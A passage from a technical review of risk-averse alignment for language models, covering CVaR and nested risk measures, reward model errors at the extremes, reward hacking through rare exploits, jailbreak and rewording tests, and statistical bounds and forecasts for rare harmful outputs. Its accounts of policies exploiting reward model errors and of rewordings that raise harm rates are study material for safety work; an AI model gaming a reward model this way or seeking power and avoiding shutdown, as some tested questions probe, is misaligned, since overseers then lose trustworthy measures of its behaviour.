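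Dabney and co-authors followed this in 2018 with implicit quantile networks. These networks take a number between 0 and 1 as an extra input and predict the return at that quantile. They learn by essentially the same rule that Liu and colleagues use for their threshold. The average prediction over quantiles from 0 to α estimates CVaR.

Dabney and co-authors then chose the action with the best risk measure at each step. Lim and Malik prove that for CVaR, this greedy rule may not produce the best policy under either the whole-trajectory or the nested criterion. In the example with the dull reply, the greedy rule applies CVaR only to the rest of the response, so it picks the dull reply and ends with a whole-response CVaR of 0.3 instead of 0.5.

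That choice agrees with nested CVaR, but in another of their examples the greedy rule and nested CVaR disagree. One action gives a sure reward of, say, 0.01. The other gives 0 if two events, each with a probability of 20%, happen in succession, and 1 otherwise. At α = 10%, the greedy rule compares a CVaR of 0.01 with one of 0.6 and picks the gamble. Nested CVaR gives the gamble a value of 0 and ranks the sure reward higher.

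Lim and Malik correct the rule by tracking the threshold, as Bäuerle and Ott do, and choosing the action with the smallest average shortfall below it. They show that the corrected rule recovers the best policy from the correct distributions if that policy is unique and depends only on the current state. They leave open whether learning always reaches those distributions.

The distribution of rewards is easier to learn when the reward comes only at the end of a response. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) explains that, without discounting, the final reward is the training target at every point in the response. A program can therefore learn the distribution for an unfinished response directly from finished ones. But because it learns from ordinary samples, it gets almost no information about a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses.

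Current distributional methods for language models also aren't risk-averse in the relevant sense. *Start Classifying* (2026) trains PPO's value model to predict a distribution, but PPO uses only its average. In *DVPO*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) predict quantiles for every token and also average them before updating the policy. They narrow the lower tail of the predictions because they regard very low values as noise in the reward. This helped on their science and mathematics tests, where average accuracy was 39.6%, compared with 37.3% for PPO. If the low values came from real harms, narrowing the tail would remove information that a risk-averse method needs.

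### Risk-aware DPO

Two methods from one research group apply nested risk measures to language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, modify DPO, which trains a policy to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Their method, Ra-DPO, adds a term for how far the policy has moved from the reference policy along each response. At every position, it takes the quantity

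log(π_ref(z | text so far) / π(z | text so far))

for each possible next token z, and summarises it with CVaR or the entropic criterion. The method then adds up the results over the whole response. With a plain average in place of the risk measure, the sum would be the token-by-token KL divergence that an earlier method, TDPO, uses.

In Ra-DPO, risk therefore means the risk of drifting from the reference policy, not of producing a harmful response. The experiments also measure drift. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews, and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data. Ra-DPO generally stayed closer to the reference policy than TDPO and was at least as accurate at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. On AlpacaEval, after a correction for length, its two versions won 53.9% and 55.7% of comparisons, against 44.7% for DPO and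 53.0% for the better version of TDPO. None of these results measures the tail of harmful outputs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content.

They chose a nested measure partly because whole-response measures can require policies that depend on history. That is a good reason in many control problems, but a weak one for a language model, which already conditions each token on all the text before it.

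### Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment

*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to safety. Its method, RSA, first trains a model for helpfulness, then trains that model on pairs in which annotators marked one response as less harmful, with the helpful model as the new reference policy. A practical version averages the weights of the helpful and safety-trained models, and the mixing ratio sets the balance between helpfulness and safety.

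The method aims to suppress unlikely but very harmful responses. In the training loss, however, the risk measure again applies to the log-ratio between two policies, this time the helpful model and the model in training. The justification is that, at the optimum, this ratio reflects the expected cost of each token. The printed formula behind this claim has a sign error that makes tokens with a higher expected cost more likely. The training loss avoids the error because it uses the annotators' choices, but the risk measure is less closely tied to actual harm than the theory suggests.

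Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs. DeepSeek-R1 judged the results for helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and for safety on 83 adversarial prompts. RSA offered a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than SACPO or Ra-DPO. In box plots for each type of harm, its safety scores also varied less than those of the other methods. These plots show variation across adversarial prompts, so the improvement concerns the prompt tail.

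Another test used R-Judge, a set of 569 multi-turn interactions, to evaluate models trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the results under injection attacks. Recall is the share of unsafe cases that a model identifies, and specificity is the share of safe cases that it does not flag as unsafe.

| Model | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 64.0% | 39.7% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% |
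| Ra-DPO, nested CVaR | 72.5% | 36.5% |
| RSA, nested entropic | 91.0% | 30.8% |
| RSA, nested CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% |

RSA with nested CVaR was the only trained model in the table that improved on both measures, though it still raised false alarms on about half of the safe cases. This test measures how well a model recognises danger, not how often it produces harmful responses. The 83 adversarial prompts come closer to measuring that rate, but they are too few to reveal a rare failure reliably. If a model gave a harmful response to each prompt once in 1,000 samples, a test with one response per prompt would have only an 8% chance of producing a harmful response.

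## Whether the reward can be trusted at its extremes

Concave reward shaping and risk measures over tokens, responses and prompts all start from a score for each response. They suppress a harmful response only if the reward model gives it a low score. But a reward model can give a harmful response an ordinary score, or a worthless response an extremely high one.

### Harms that score as ordinary

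In the three-response example, the reference policy gives a harmful response 1% of the time, and the reward model always scores it −4. Suppose instead that the reward model gives 2% of the harmful responses a score of 0, the same as ordinary ones. These missed harmful responses make up 2 in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses. The table shows how often each optimal policy gives a harmful response.

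| Policy | Harms scored −4 | Harms scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.98% | 0.020% |
| Raw reward, β = 1.8 | 0.09% | 0.017% |
| Inada curve, β = 1 | 0.0003% | 0.017% |
| CVaR at α = 10%, β = 1 | 4 in 10²⁰ | 0.020% |

The Inada curve and CVaR nearly eliminate the harmful responses that the reward model detects, but barely reduce the ones it misses. Any curve gives two responses with the same score the same utility, so the closed-form solution multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. A harmful response scored as ordinary therefore keeps its reference odds of 1 to 4,450 against an ordinary response, however steep the curve is. The same is true of CVaR at any level, because its optimal policy also comes from a curve on the score. Missed harms become slightly rarer only because training moves probability towards excellent responses, and the Inada policy still produces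 them about 17,000 times as often as a bound of one in 100 million allows.

The outcome is worse if the reward model gives high scores to the harms it misses, as it might to detailed, clearly written instructions for a poison. If it scored them 2, like excellent responses, the Inada policy would produce them 0.05% of the time, more often than the reference policy does. As β approaches zero, that share rises towards 0.2%.

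The 2% is only an illustration, and error rates can be far higher on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, tested reward models on pairs of responses to such prompts, one safe and one harmful. A standard reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of the pairs.

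The missed harms in the example would barely affect the result of an ordinary accuracy test. They make up 2 in 10,000 responses and score 4 points too high, which adds only 0.0008 points to the average error. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees a good policy, but that at any fixed level of error, training can still produce a policy far worse than the best one. This happens mainly because training moves the policy towards responses that were uncommon in the data used to check the reward model. They also show that similar problems persist with the kinds of penalty that RLHF uses to keep the policy near the reference.

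A real network might get below the floor in the table, because learning to avoid the recognised harms may also make it avoid missed harms that resemble them. But the objective doesn't reward this, and the KL penalty pulls the missed harms back towards their reference odds. A developer who wants to lower the floor itself needs information that the score doesn't contain, such as scores from a second judge that makes different mistakes.

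### Errors at the top of the scale

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the measured reward as true quality plus an error, and ask whether a KL penalty stops a policy from gaining reward through error rather than quality. This depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, without any gain in quality.

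Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses once in 100 raises its average reward by about 15, at a KL of 0.15. A policy that gives responses scoring above a million needs to do so only once in 100,000 to gain the same 15, at a KL of only 0.0003. The more extreme the error a policy exploits, the less KL it needs for the same gain. With a tail this heavy, Z(x) in the closed-form solution is infinite, so no best policy exists. A language model has only finitely many possible responses, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but the same thing happens in practice if a few rewards are large enough.

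These exploits are also rare outputs, and they have the highest rewards. CVaR gives them no extra credit, but it doesn't penalise them either.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without limit as β shrinks. They doubt that independence holds in practice. Their tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, mostly pointed to light tails. When the larger model scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, the rewards were roughly normally distributed. A search algorithm found high-scoring strings of tokens, but they were extremely improbable. A policy that gave the best of them in 1% of its responses would have a KL of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

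A curve that is bounded above blocks the strategy even when the error is heavy-tailed. With rewards capped at 5, the policy that exploits errors once in 100 gains less than 0.05, and the one that does so once in 100,000 gains less than 0.00005. More extreme exploits now earn less instead of the same amount. If the curve never exceeds U, training can raise the odds of an exploit against an ordinary response o by at most a factor of

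exp((U − u(r_o))/β).

For the log-sigmoid curve with o at the reference reward, this factor is 2^(1/β). It equals 2 at β = 1 but about 10 billion at β = 0.03, so a cap offers little protection if the KL penalty is very weak.

Some concave curves have no cap. The Inada curve rises as log(1 + r) at high rewards, so under the 1/t³ tail the objective has a maximum only if β is above 1/3. It would have no maximum at β = 0.2, the value that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used.

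The cap also has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a developer bounds the average reward instead, a policy can get close to the bound through rare exploits and then reduce its KL almost to zero, with no improvement in quality. They add that a cap can misstate the goal. Stock returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so a trading agent whose rewards are clipped would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. Capping only high rewards avoids that problem for harms, because it leaves low rewards unchanged.

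Fu and colleagues tested caps in ordinary training. A fixed ceiling on the reward raised the win rate in much the same way as a stronger KL penalty. But a model trained with each reward clipped to within one standard deviation of a running average won 0.0% of its length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. A likely reason is that the running average rises with the policy's rewards, which raises the ceiling too. The failed model's answers were more than three times as long as those of the model before reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore supports caps as a defence against padding and similar tricks, but it did not measure harm.

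### A penalty that counts rare exploits

A developer can also leave the reward alone and change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence. (They are not the group that developed Ra-DPO.) For an order ρ above 1, it is

D_ρ(π ‖ π_ref) = log(average of (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(ρ−1) over responses drawn from π) / (ρ − 1).

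As ρ approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making one rare response 10 million times more likely adds little to it if the policy still seldom gives that response. The Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio. At order 2, it is 11.5 for the policy that exploits errors once in 100 responses and 18.4 for the policy that exploits them once in 100,000. The Rényi divergence therefore rises as the exploits become more extreme, whereas KL falls.

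The optimal policy also changes when the developer limits the divergence at order 2. It multiplies each response's reference probability by the amount by which its reward exceeds a threshold, then rescales. Responses below the threshold get zero probability. In the three-response example, a limit of about 0.23 puts the threshold at −1. The policy then gives an excellent response 25% of the time, as the Inada policy does, and never gives a harmful response that scored −4. Missed harms that scored 0 still appear 0.017% of the time, because this policy also depends only on the score.

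Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the rise in average measured reward, but they don't prove that true quality improves. The theorem covers heavy tails only if the chance of a reward above t falls at least as fast as e^(−(t/k)^θ) for some positive k and θ, which excludes the 1/t³ tail.

The first experiment used GRPO and a small reward model to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. Raising the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10, while keeping its sign, made the tails artificially heavy. At the power 8, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 3 becomes 6,561. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the results on 128 held-out prompts. With a KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed as training continued. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and then levelled off.

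This shows that the penalty can prevent a collapse, but not that it works better than a simpler remedy. The artificial transformation is a reward curve that gets steeper at the top, which a developer could undo by taking a root. The main experiments did not include a capped reward. Every run used β = 1, and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL for the same policy, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

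The second experiment used a real weakness in a reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by passing it token sequences directly, without the prompt. Such sequences can score highly even when they are nonsense as text. With a KL penalty, the attacked model's rewards kept rising while a separate reward model's scores eventually fell. At orders 2 and 4, the two scores tended to rise together and then level off. The rewards had a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty, so a policy can find extreme errors that don't appear in ordinary samples, like those in the tests by Kwa and colleagues. Neither experiment counted harmful responses.

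### When one response could have several rewards

A concave curve on a single score isn't risk-averse about that score being wrong. It becomes so if the reward model gives a range of possible rewards for each response and the developer applies the curve before averaging. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is never higher than the function of the average:

average of u(r) ≤ u(average of r).

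The earlier response with nine scores of 3 and one of −4 averages 2.3. The Inada curve turns that average into 1.19, which beats the 1.10 of a response that everyone scores 2. If the developer applies the curve to each grader's score before averaging, the disputed response gets 0.45 and loses. The objection of one grader in ten therefore matters only if the developer applies the curve first.

Standard reward models average people's preferences too early, and they average the wrong quantity. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people disagree for reasons missing from the data, a standard reward model ranks responses by how often people prefer them to the alternatives, with no separate weight for how strongly people feel. In their example, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so training removes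 this information, which a minority badly needs. They also prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking of responses by average utility from comparisons alone.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of utilities for each response from the same comparisons. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values. A cautious developer can then score each response by a low quantile of its distribution. The table shows the results on the jailbreak pairs and the accuracy at picking the more helpful of two responses to harmless prompts.

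| Reward model | Score used | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values | Average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the 1% quantile roughly halved the standard model's error rate but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. This is the best evidence that modelling disagreement can lower the floor set by missed harms, because it changes which responses score badly. But Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train a policy on them.

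Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained policies with a reward model built on Llama-3 8B. The model predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 qualities such as helpfulness and safety, then combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. For risk-averse training, Dorka applied −e^(−λr), where λ sets the degree of caution, to each quantile r and averaged the results. Dorka also trained a comparison policy on the plain average of the quantiles.

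The cautious policy had higher values at the 5% to 25% quantiles and about the same average reward. Dorka concludes that it gives fewer extremely poor responses. But these quantiles describe the range of possible rewards for a response, not the policy's worst responses, and they come from the same reward model used in training. If that model is confidently wrong about a harm, neither the training nor the test will reveal the error. The reward model scored 91.1% on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while a similar model that predicts single values scored slightly higher, at 92.2%.

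Later work mostly concerns a different source of uncertainty, the reward model's own ignorance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score for each response:

−β × log(average of e^(−r/β) over the possible rewards of that response).

This is the exponential criterion with a = 1/β, applied to one response instead of to everything the policy might produce. Suppose nine of a developer's ten reward models score a harmful response 0, the same as an ordinary one, and the tenth scores it −4. At β = 1, the cautious score is −1.85, which divides the response's odds by 6.4. The plain average of −0.4 would divide them by only 1.5. If all ten models score the harmful response 0, its odds don't change.

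Hahami and colleagues recommend the mean minus the variance divided by 2β as a default, because small sets of reward models give poor estimates of anything more detailed. This shortcut is exact for normally distributed rewards but can be very inaccurate when only a few models give a response a low score. With the ten scores above and β = 0.1, it gives −8.4, far below any model's score. The work is purely theoretical, and its formula is only as accurate as the estimate of uncertainty. Reversing the signs in the derivation gives an optimistic score that rates uncertain responses higher.

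Other recent methods handle uncertainty more simply. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses the median as the reward and gives less weight in training to responses with a wide range of possible rewards. This weighting reduces noise, but it isn't risk-averse, because it reduces the effect of an uncertain response whether the response scored well or badly. The reward model may be unsure about very bad responses because they are unusual, and the policy would then learn less from them. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares many uncertainty-aware reward models but deliberately leaves out policy training. None of these papers gives an independent count of how often a policy trained with such methods produces very bad responses.

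### CVaR with corrupted comparisons

Wrong labels in the preference data can distort CVaR more than they distort an average, because errors about the worst outcomes also get up to 1/α times the weight. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) work out how much damage an adversary can do by flipping labels.

In this setting, an agent performs a task K times, and after each attempt a person compares the result with a fixed reference attempt. An adversary sees the honest answer and may flip it, up to C times in total. The agent is given this limit. The true reward must be a linear function of d known features. The agent gives less weight to comparisons that involve features it has little data on, because false answers do the most damage there. It sets each weight before receiving the answer, then plans as if the most favourable reward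 consistent with the data were true.

With high probability, the agent's total shortfall in CVaR compared with the best policy is at most about

d × (√(K/α) + C/α),

apart from smaller terms, logarithms and a factor for how clearly comparisons reveal the reward. Lowering α from 10% to 0.1% multiplies the part due to honest noise by 10 and the part due to flipped labels by 100. At α = one in a million, a single flipped label adds at least a million to the bound, so the guarantee is empty until the agent has made millions of attempts. If a constant 2% of labels are wrong, C grows with K, and the bound on the shortfall per attempt levels off near 0.02 × d/α instead of shrinking to zero. More data of the same quality therefore can't bring this guarantee down any further.

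Ni and Lai tested the method on an artificial two-step problem with nine possible choices and four outcomes, at α = 20%. When an adversary flipped 20 labels in 6,000 attempts, the method's total shortfall averaged about 2,600 to 2,700 across four kinds of attack, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 for a version that weighted all comparisons equally. A version that ignored corruption sometimes had an even smaller shortfall, but its estimates of the reward's uncertainty became invalid when the adversary flipped many labels. Ni and Lai did not test a language model, and their guarantee would not apply directly to one, because it requires a reward that is linear in known features and a planner that always finds the exact optimum.

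## How often fine-tuned models still produce harmful outputs

A tester can measure how often a finished model produces harmful outputs, whatever reward it was trained on, by sending it the same request thousands of times and counting the harmful answers. Angell and colleagues did this with five small, safety-trained open-weight models. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, and sent them as written, with no attempt to trick the model. For each request they collected 10,000 random samples and one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the likeliest next token. An automatic judge scored every response from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful response.

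| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful response in 10,000, so a request counts the same whether one of its responses was harmful or 5,000 were. A request that gets a harmful response once in 14,000 tries, on average, has about an even chance of being counted. Many of the requests in the 74% could therefore produce harmful responses at a rate near one in 10,000, which is rare by the standards of an ordinary test but thousands of times higher than a bound of one in 100 million.

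The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did. After 1,000 samples per request, the order reversed.

Most of these harms are probably well short of catastrophic. One response that the judge scored 0.75 warned that forging a passport is illegal, then began listing general steps "for educational purposes".

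These results show how often the models produce harmful outputs, but not whether a reward curve or a risk measure would reduce them more. The five models differ in size, data and training method, and nobody trained them to compare the two remedies, so Olmo's advantage over Llama is not evidence for either. A fair comparison would need two policies trained from the same reference policy to the same KL divergence. Testing them would be feasible. A tester would need about 470,000 responses from each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a harm rate of one in 10,000 from one in 20,000, and Angell and colleagues drew more than three million from each model.

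### What the judge counts as harm

With this many samples, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000. With 10,000 samples per request, it would wrongly flag at least one response for 63% of requests, and a perfectly safe model would look almost as bad as Qwen2.5-7B.

Olmo's result suggests that the judge's false alarms don't explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's flagged requests. If the judge wrongly flagged harmless responses at the same rate for every request, that rate could hardly have been above one in 50,000, or more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests would have had a flag. At that rate, false alarms would account for only about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points. The judge may wrongly flag Llama's harmless responses more often than Olmo's, but it would have to do so several times as often to explain the gap between the models.

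Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared judges directly. They sent 50 harmful requests, again unchanged, to Llama 2-7B-Chat and collected 100 responses to each. The share of requests with at least one "successful" response depended on who was judging:

- A keyword search, which counts any response that contains no standard refusal phrase, gave 100%.
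- A classifier trained on human preferences gave 80%.
- Qwen3-30B, a language model that followed StrongREJECT's written criteria, gave 50%.
- An informal manual review gave about 42%.

When Nguyen and colleagues drew a single response to each request, all three automatic judges rated 0% of the responses harmful. Repeated sampling therefore exposed real failures, but the keyword search more than doubled their apparent number. Some of the responses it counted as failures were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

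The disagreement was even larger when Nguyen and colleagues translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, the keyword search counted 144 of 150 attempts as successes and Qwen3 counted 4. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses just translated the request back into English.

The manual figure isn't a firm standard either, because it rests on one author's subjective judgment, though it agrees well with Qwen3 on the cases Qwen3 counted as successes. Angell and colleagues also used a StrongREJECT judge, but with a different model, so their figures are probably more comparable to the 50% than to the 100%.

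Judges can also miss harm. A judge that recognises only half the harmful responses halves the measured rate, and a capable model that was trying to deceive might produce harms that the judge seldom recognises. Harms that the reward model scored as ordinary are a particular worry, because training left them in place and a judge with the same blind spots would miss them in testing.

### What a run without harm can prove

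Suppose a tester draws n independent responses to one prompt and finds no harm. If the probability of harm is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that expression to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If p were higher than about 3/n, the test would have found at least one harmful response more than 95% of the time. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that p is no higher than that.

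For 257 of the 313 requests, Olmo gave no harmful response in 10,000 samples. For any one of those requests, chosen in advance, this rules out a harm probability above 3 in 10,000, but it is far from showing that the model is safe. A tester would need 300 million harmless responses to a single prompt to support a bound of one in 100 million.

Testing many prompts at once weakens the bound further. If each of 313 bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 16 could be wrong. For 95% confidence that all 313 hold, each bound has to rise from 3/n to about 8.7/n. If the judge catches only half the harmful outputs, each bound also doubles.

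When a test finds harmful responses, the tester can put both a lower and an upper limit on their rate. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. When a test finds none, the lower limit is zero, so the test can't distinguish a model that never gives a harmful response from one that rarely does.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, found a way to raise that lower limit above zero. They treat the possible responses to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The model assigns a probability to each token, so a program can multiply along a branch to get the exact probability of reaching its end. The method works as follows:

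1. The program explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm.
2. When the judge marks a partial response as harmful, every continuation of it counts as harmful too, and the program adds the branch's probability to a running total.
3. Branches that the program hasn't explored add nothing to the total.

Even if the program searched in the wrong places, the total can only be too low, so it is a certain lower bound on the probability of harm, without the 5% chance of error.

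Nazeri and colleagues limited this search and plain sampling to 1,000 generated tokens each. In one test on Llama-3.2-3B, plain sampling found no harmful outputs and gave an upper bound of 5.2% on their probability. The search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million. The range between these bounds is very wide, but the lower bound is enough to show that the model exceeds a limit of one in 100 million on this prompt. If the true probability equaled the lower bound, a tester using plain sampling would need about seven million responses for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once.

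On Phi-4, the search found a lower bound of only 2 or 3 in 10¹⁴. The true probability of a harmful output could be far higher, so this result is inconclusive. A lower bound can prove that a model breaks a safety limit, but proving that it stays within one requires an upper bound, which still comes from plain sampling. With 1,000 tokens, plain sampling produced about 12 responses from Phi-4 and an upper bound of around 26%.

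Each bound also applies only to particular sampling settings, including the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. In the test on Llama-3.2-3B, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the lower bound from 4 in 10 million to 4 in 10¹⁹. On another prompt, the bound was highest at a temperature of 0.4. A developer therefore can't assume that a test at one temperature applies at others, or that a lower temperature is always safer.

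The proof also does not cover the judge's mistakes. In three of the tests, the judge simply searched for any of three listed terms, so a response that used one of them in a warning would have counted as harmful.

### Rarer harms and reworded requests

Ten thousand direct samples are too few to accurately estimate probabilities far below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated these with importance sampling, which draws samples from a proposal model and corrects for the difference between that model and the one being tested. With 1,000 draws per request, most of their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy.

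They also tested importance sampling on questions that don't ask for anything harmful, 20 that might lead a model to flatter the user and 20 that might lead it to invent facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

However, the comparison on harmful requests left out any request for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harm. Importance sampling would be most useful for these requests, but the comparison did not test its accuracy on them. An extremely low estimate might mean that the harm is extremely rare, or only that the proposal model missed it.

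More surprisingly, rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, even though the meaning generally stayed the same. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. The table shows the results for one request, about how to spread xenophobic attitudes.

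| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9 in 10 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

For Llama, the estimated probability of a harmful response rose by a factor of about two million. Choosing the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate such an increase. But when Angell and colleagues directly sampled responses to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful ones appeared after fewer draws, in line with the estimates.

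Responses that are very rare under one wording of a prompt can therefore be common under another. This makes it harder to certify a model one prompt at a time, since a bound for one wording can be useless for the next. It may make training easier, because a harm that would take millions of draws to find under the original wording appears in about one response in four under another. A developer who trains on many rewordings could therefore collect plenty of examples without a proposal model. Angell and colleagues did not train on the rewordings, so it is not known whether the improvement would carry over to the original wording.

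### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer who tests a thousand prompts wants to know about the millions that users will send. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of those prompts with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They start from each test prompt's own probability of producing the harm. Let pₙ be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, so that p₁₀₀₀ is roughly the worst probability to expect among 1,000 prompts. Their assumption about the top of the distribution comes to

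−ln pₙ = B × n^(−g),

where B and g are positive constants. On a graph of −ln(−ln pₙ) against ln n, this is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten test prompts with the highest probabilities and extend it to larger n.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives p₁₀₀ = one in a million and p₁₀₀₀ = one in 100,000. Then −ln pₙ is 13.8 at n = 100 and 11.5 at n = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by 0.833. Two more such steps lead to n = 100,000 and

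−ln pₙ = 11.5 × 0.833² ≈ 8.0.

The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore e^(−8.0), or about one in 3,000, which is much higher than that of any prompt in the test.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used some of the prompts to forecast the worst probability among others. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, also a hundredfold step, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the worked example, that would put the true value between one in 300 and one in 30,000.

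Some of the errors were much larger. Over all the test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts instead of the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a deployment look safer than it is.

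Many small probabilities can add up, so the worst prompt isn't always the main danger. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each prompt once. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were off by about 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

These experiments avoided sampling by directly calculating the probability of one exact sentence. They test the extrapolation well but real harm less well, since a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts, and counted a response as harmful if it contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test prompt. But 500 responses can't measure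 probabilities much below one in 500, so the smaller error comes from a range of probabilities that is much easier to forecast.

Another experiment tested for harm without a malicious user. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, which developers use to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of choosing the bad option was off by about 15% on average. On a logarithmic scale, its average error was half that of the log-normal method. The model may act differently in an open-ended task than its answers suggest.

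The formula pessimistically assumes that −ln pₙ shrinks towards zero as n grows, which means pₙ approaches one. With enough prompts, the forecast therefore always includes one that is almost certain to produce the harm. Jones and colleagues motivate the formula by analogy with the way models improve during training, which is plausible but not a proof. If safety training caps pₙ below one, the forecast will be too high once n is large enough.

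A more serious problem is that the method assumes deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, but attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would take six.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their importance-sampling estimates. If a share s of prompts has a harm probability at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that level is 1 − sⁿ. They estimated s from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and correctly predicted the results for the other 70%. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most requests had versions in both groups. Predicting results for entirely new requests would be harder.

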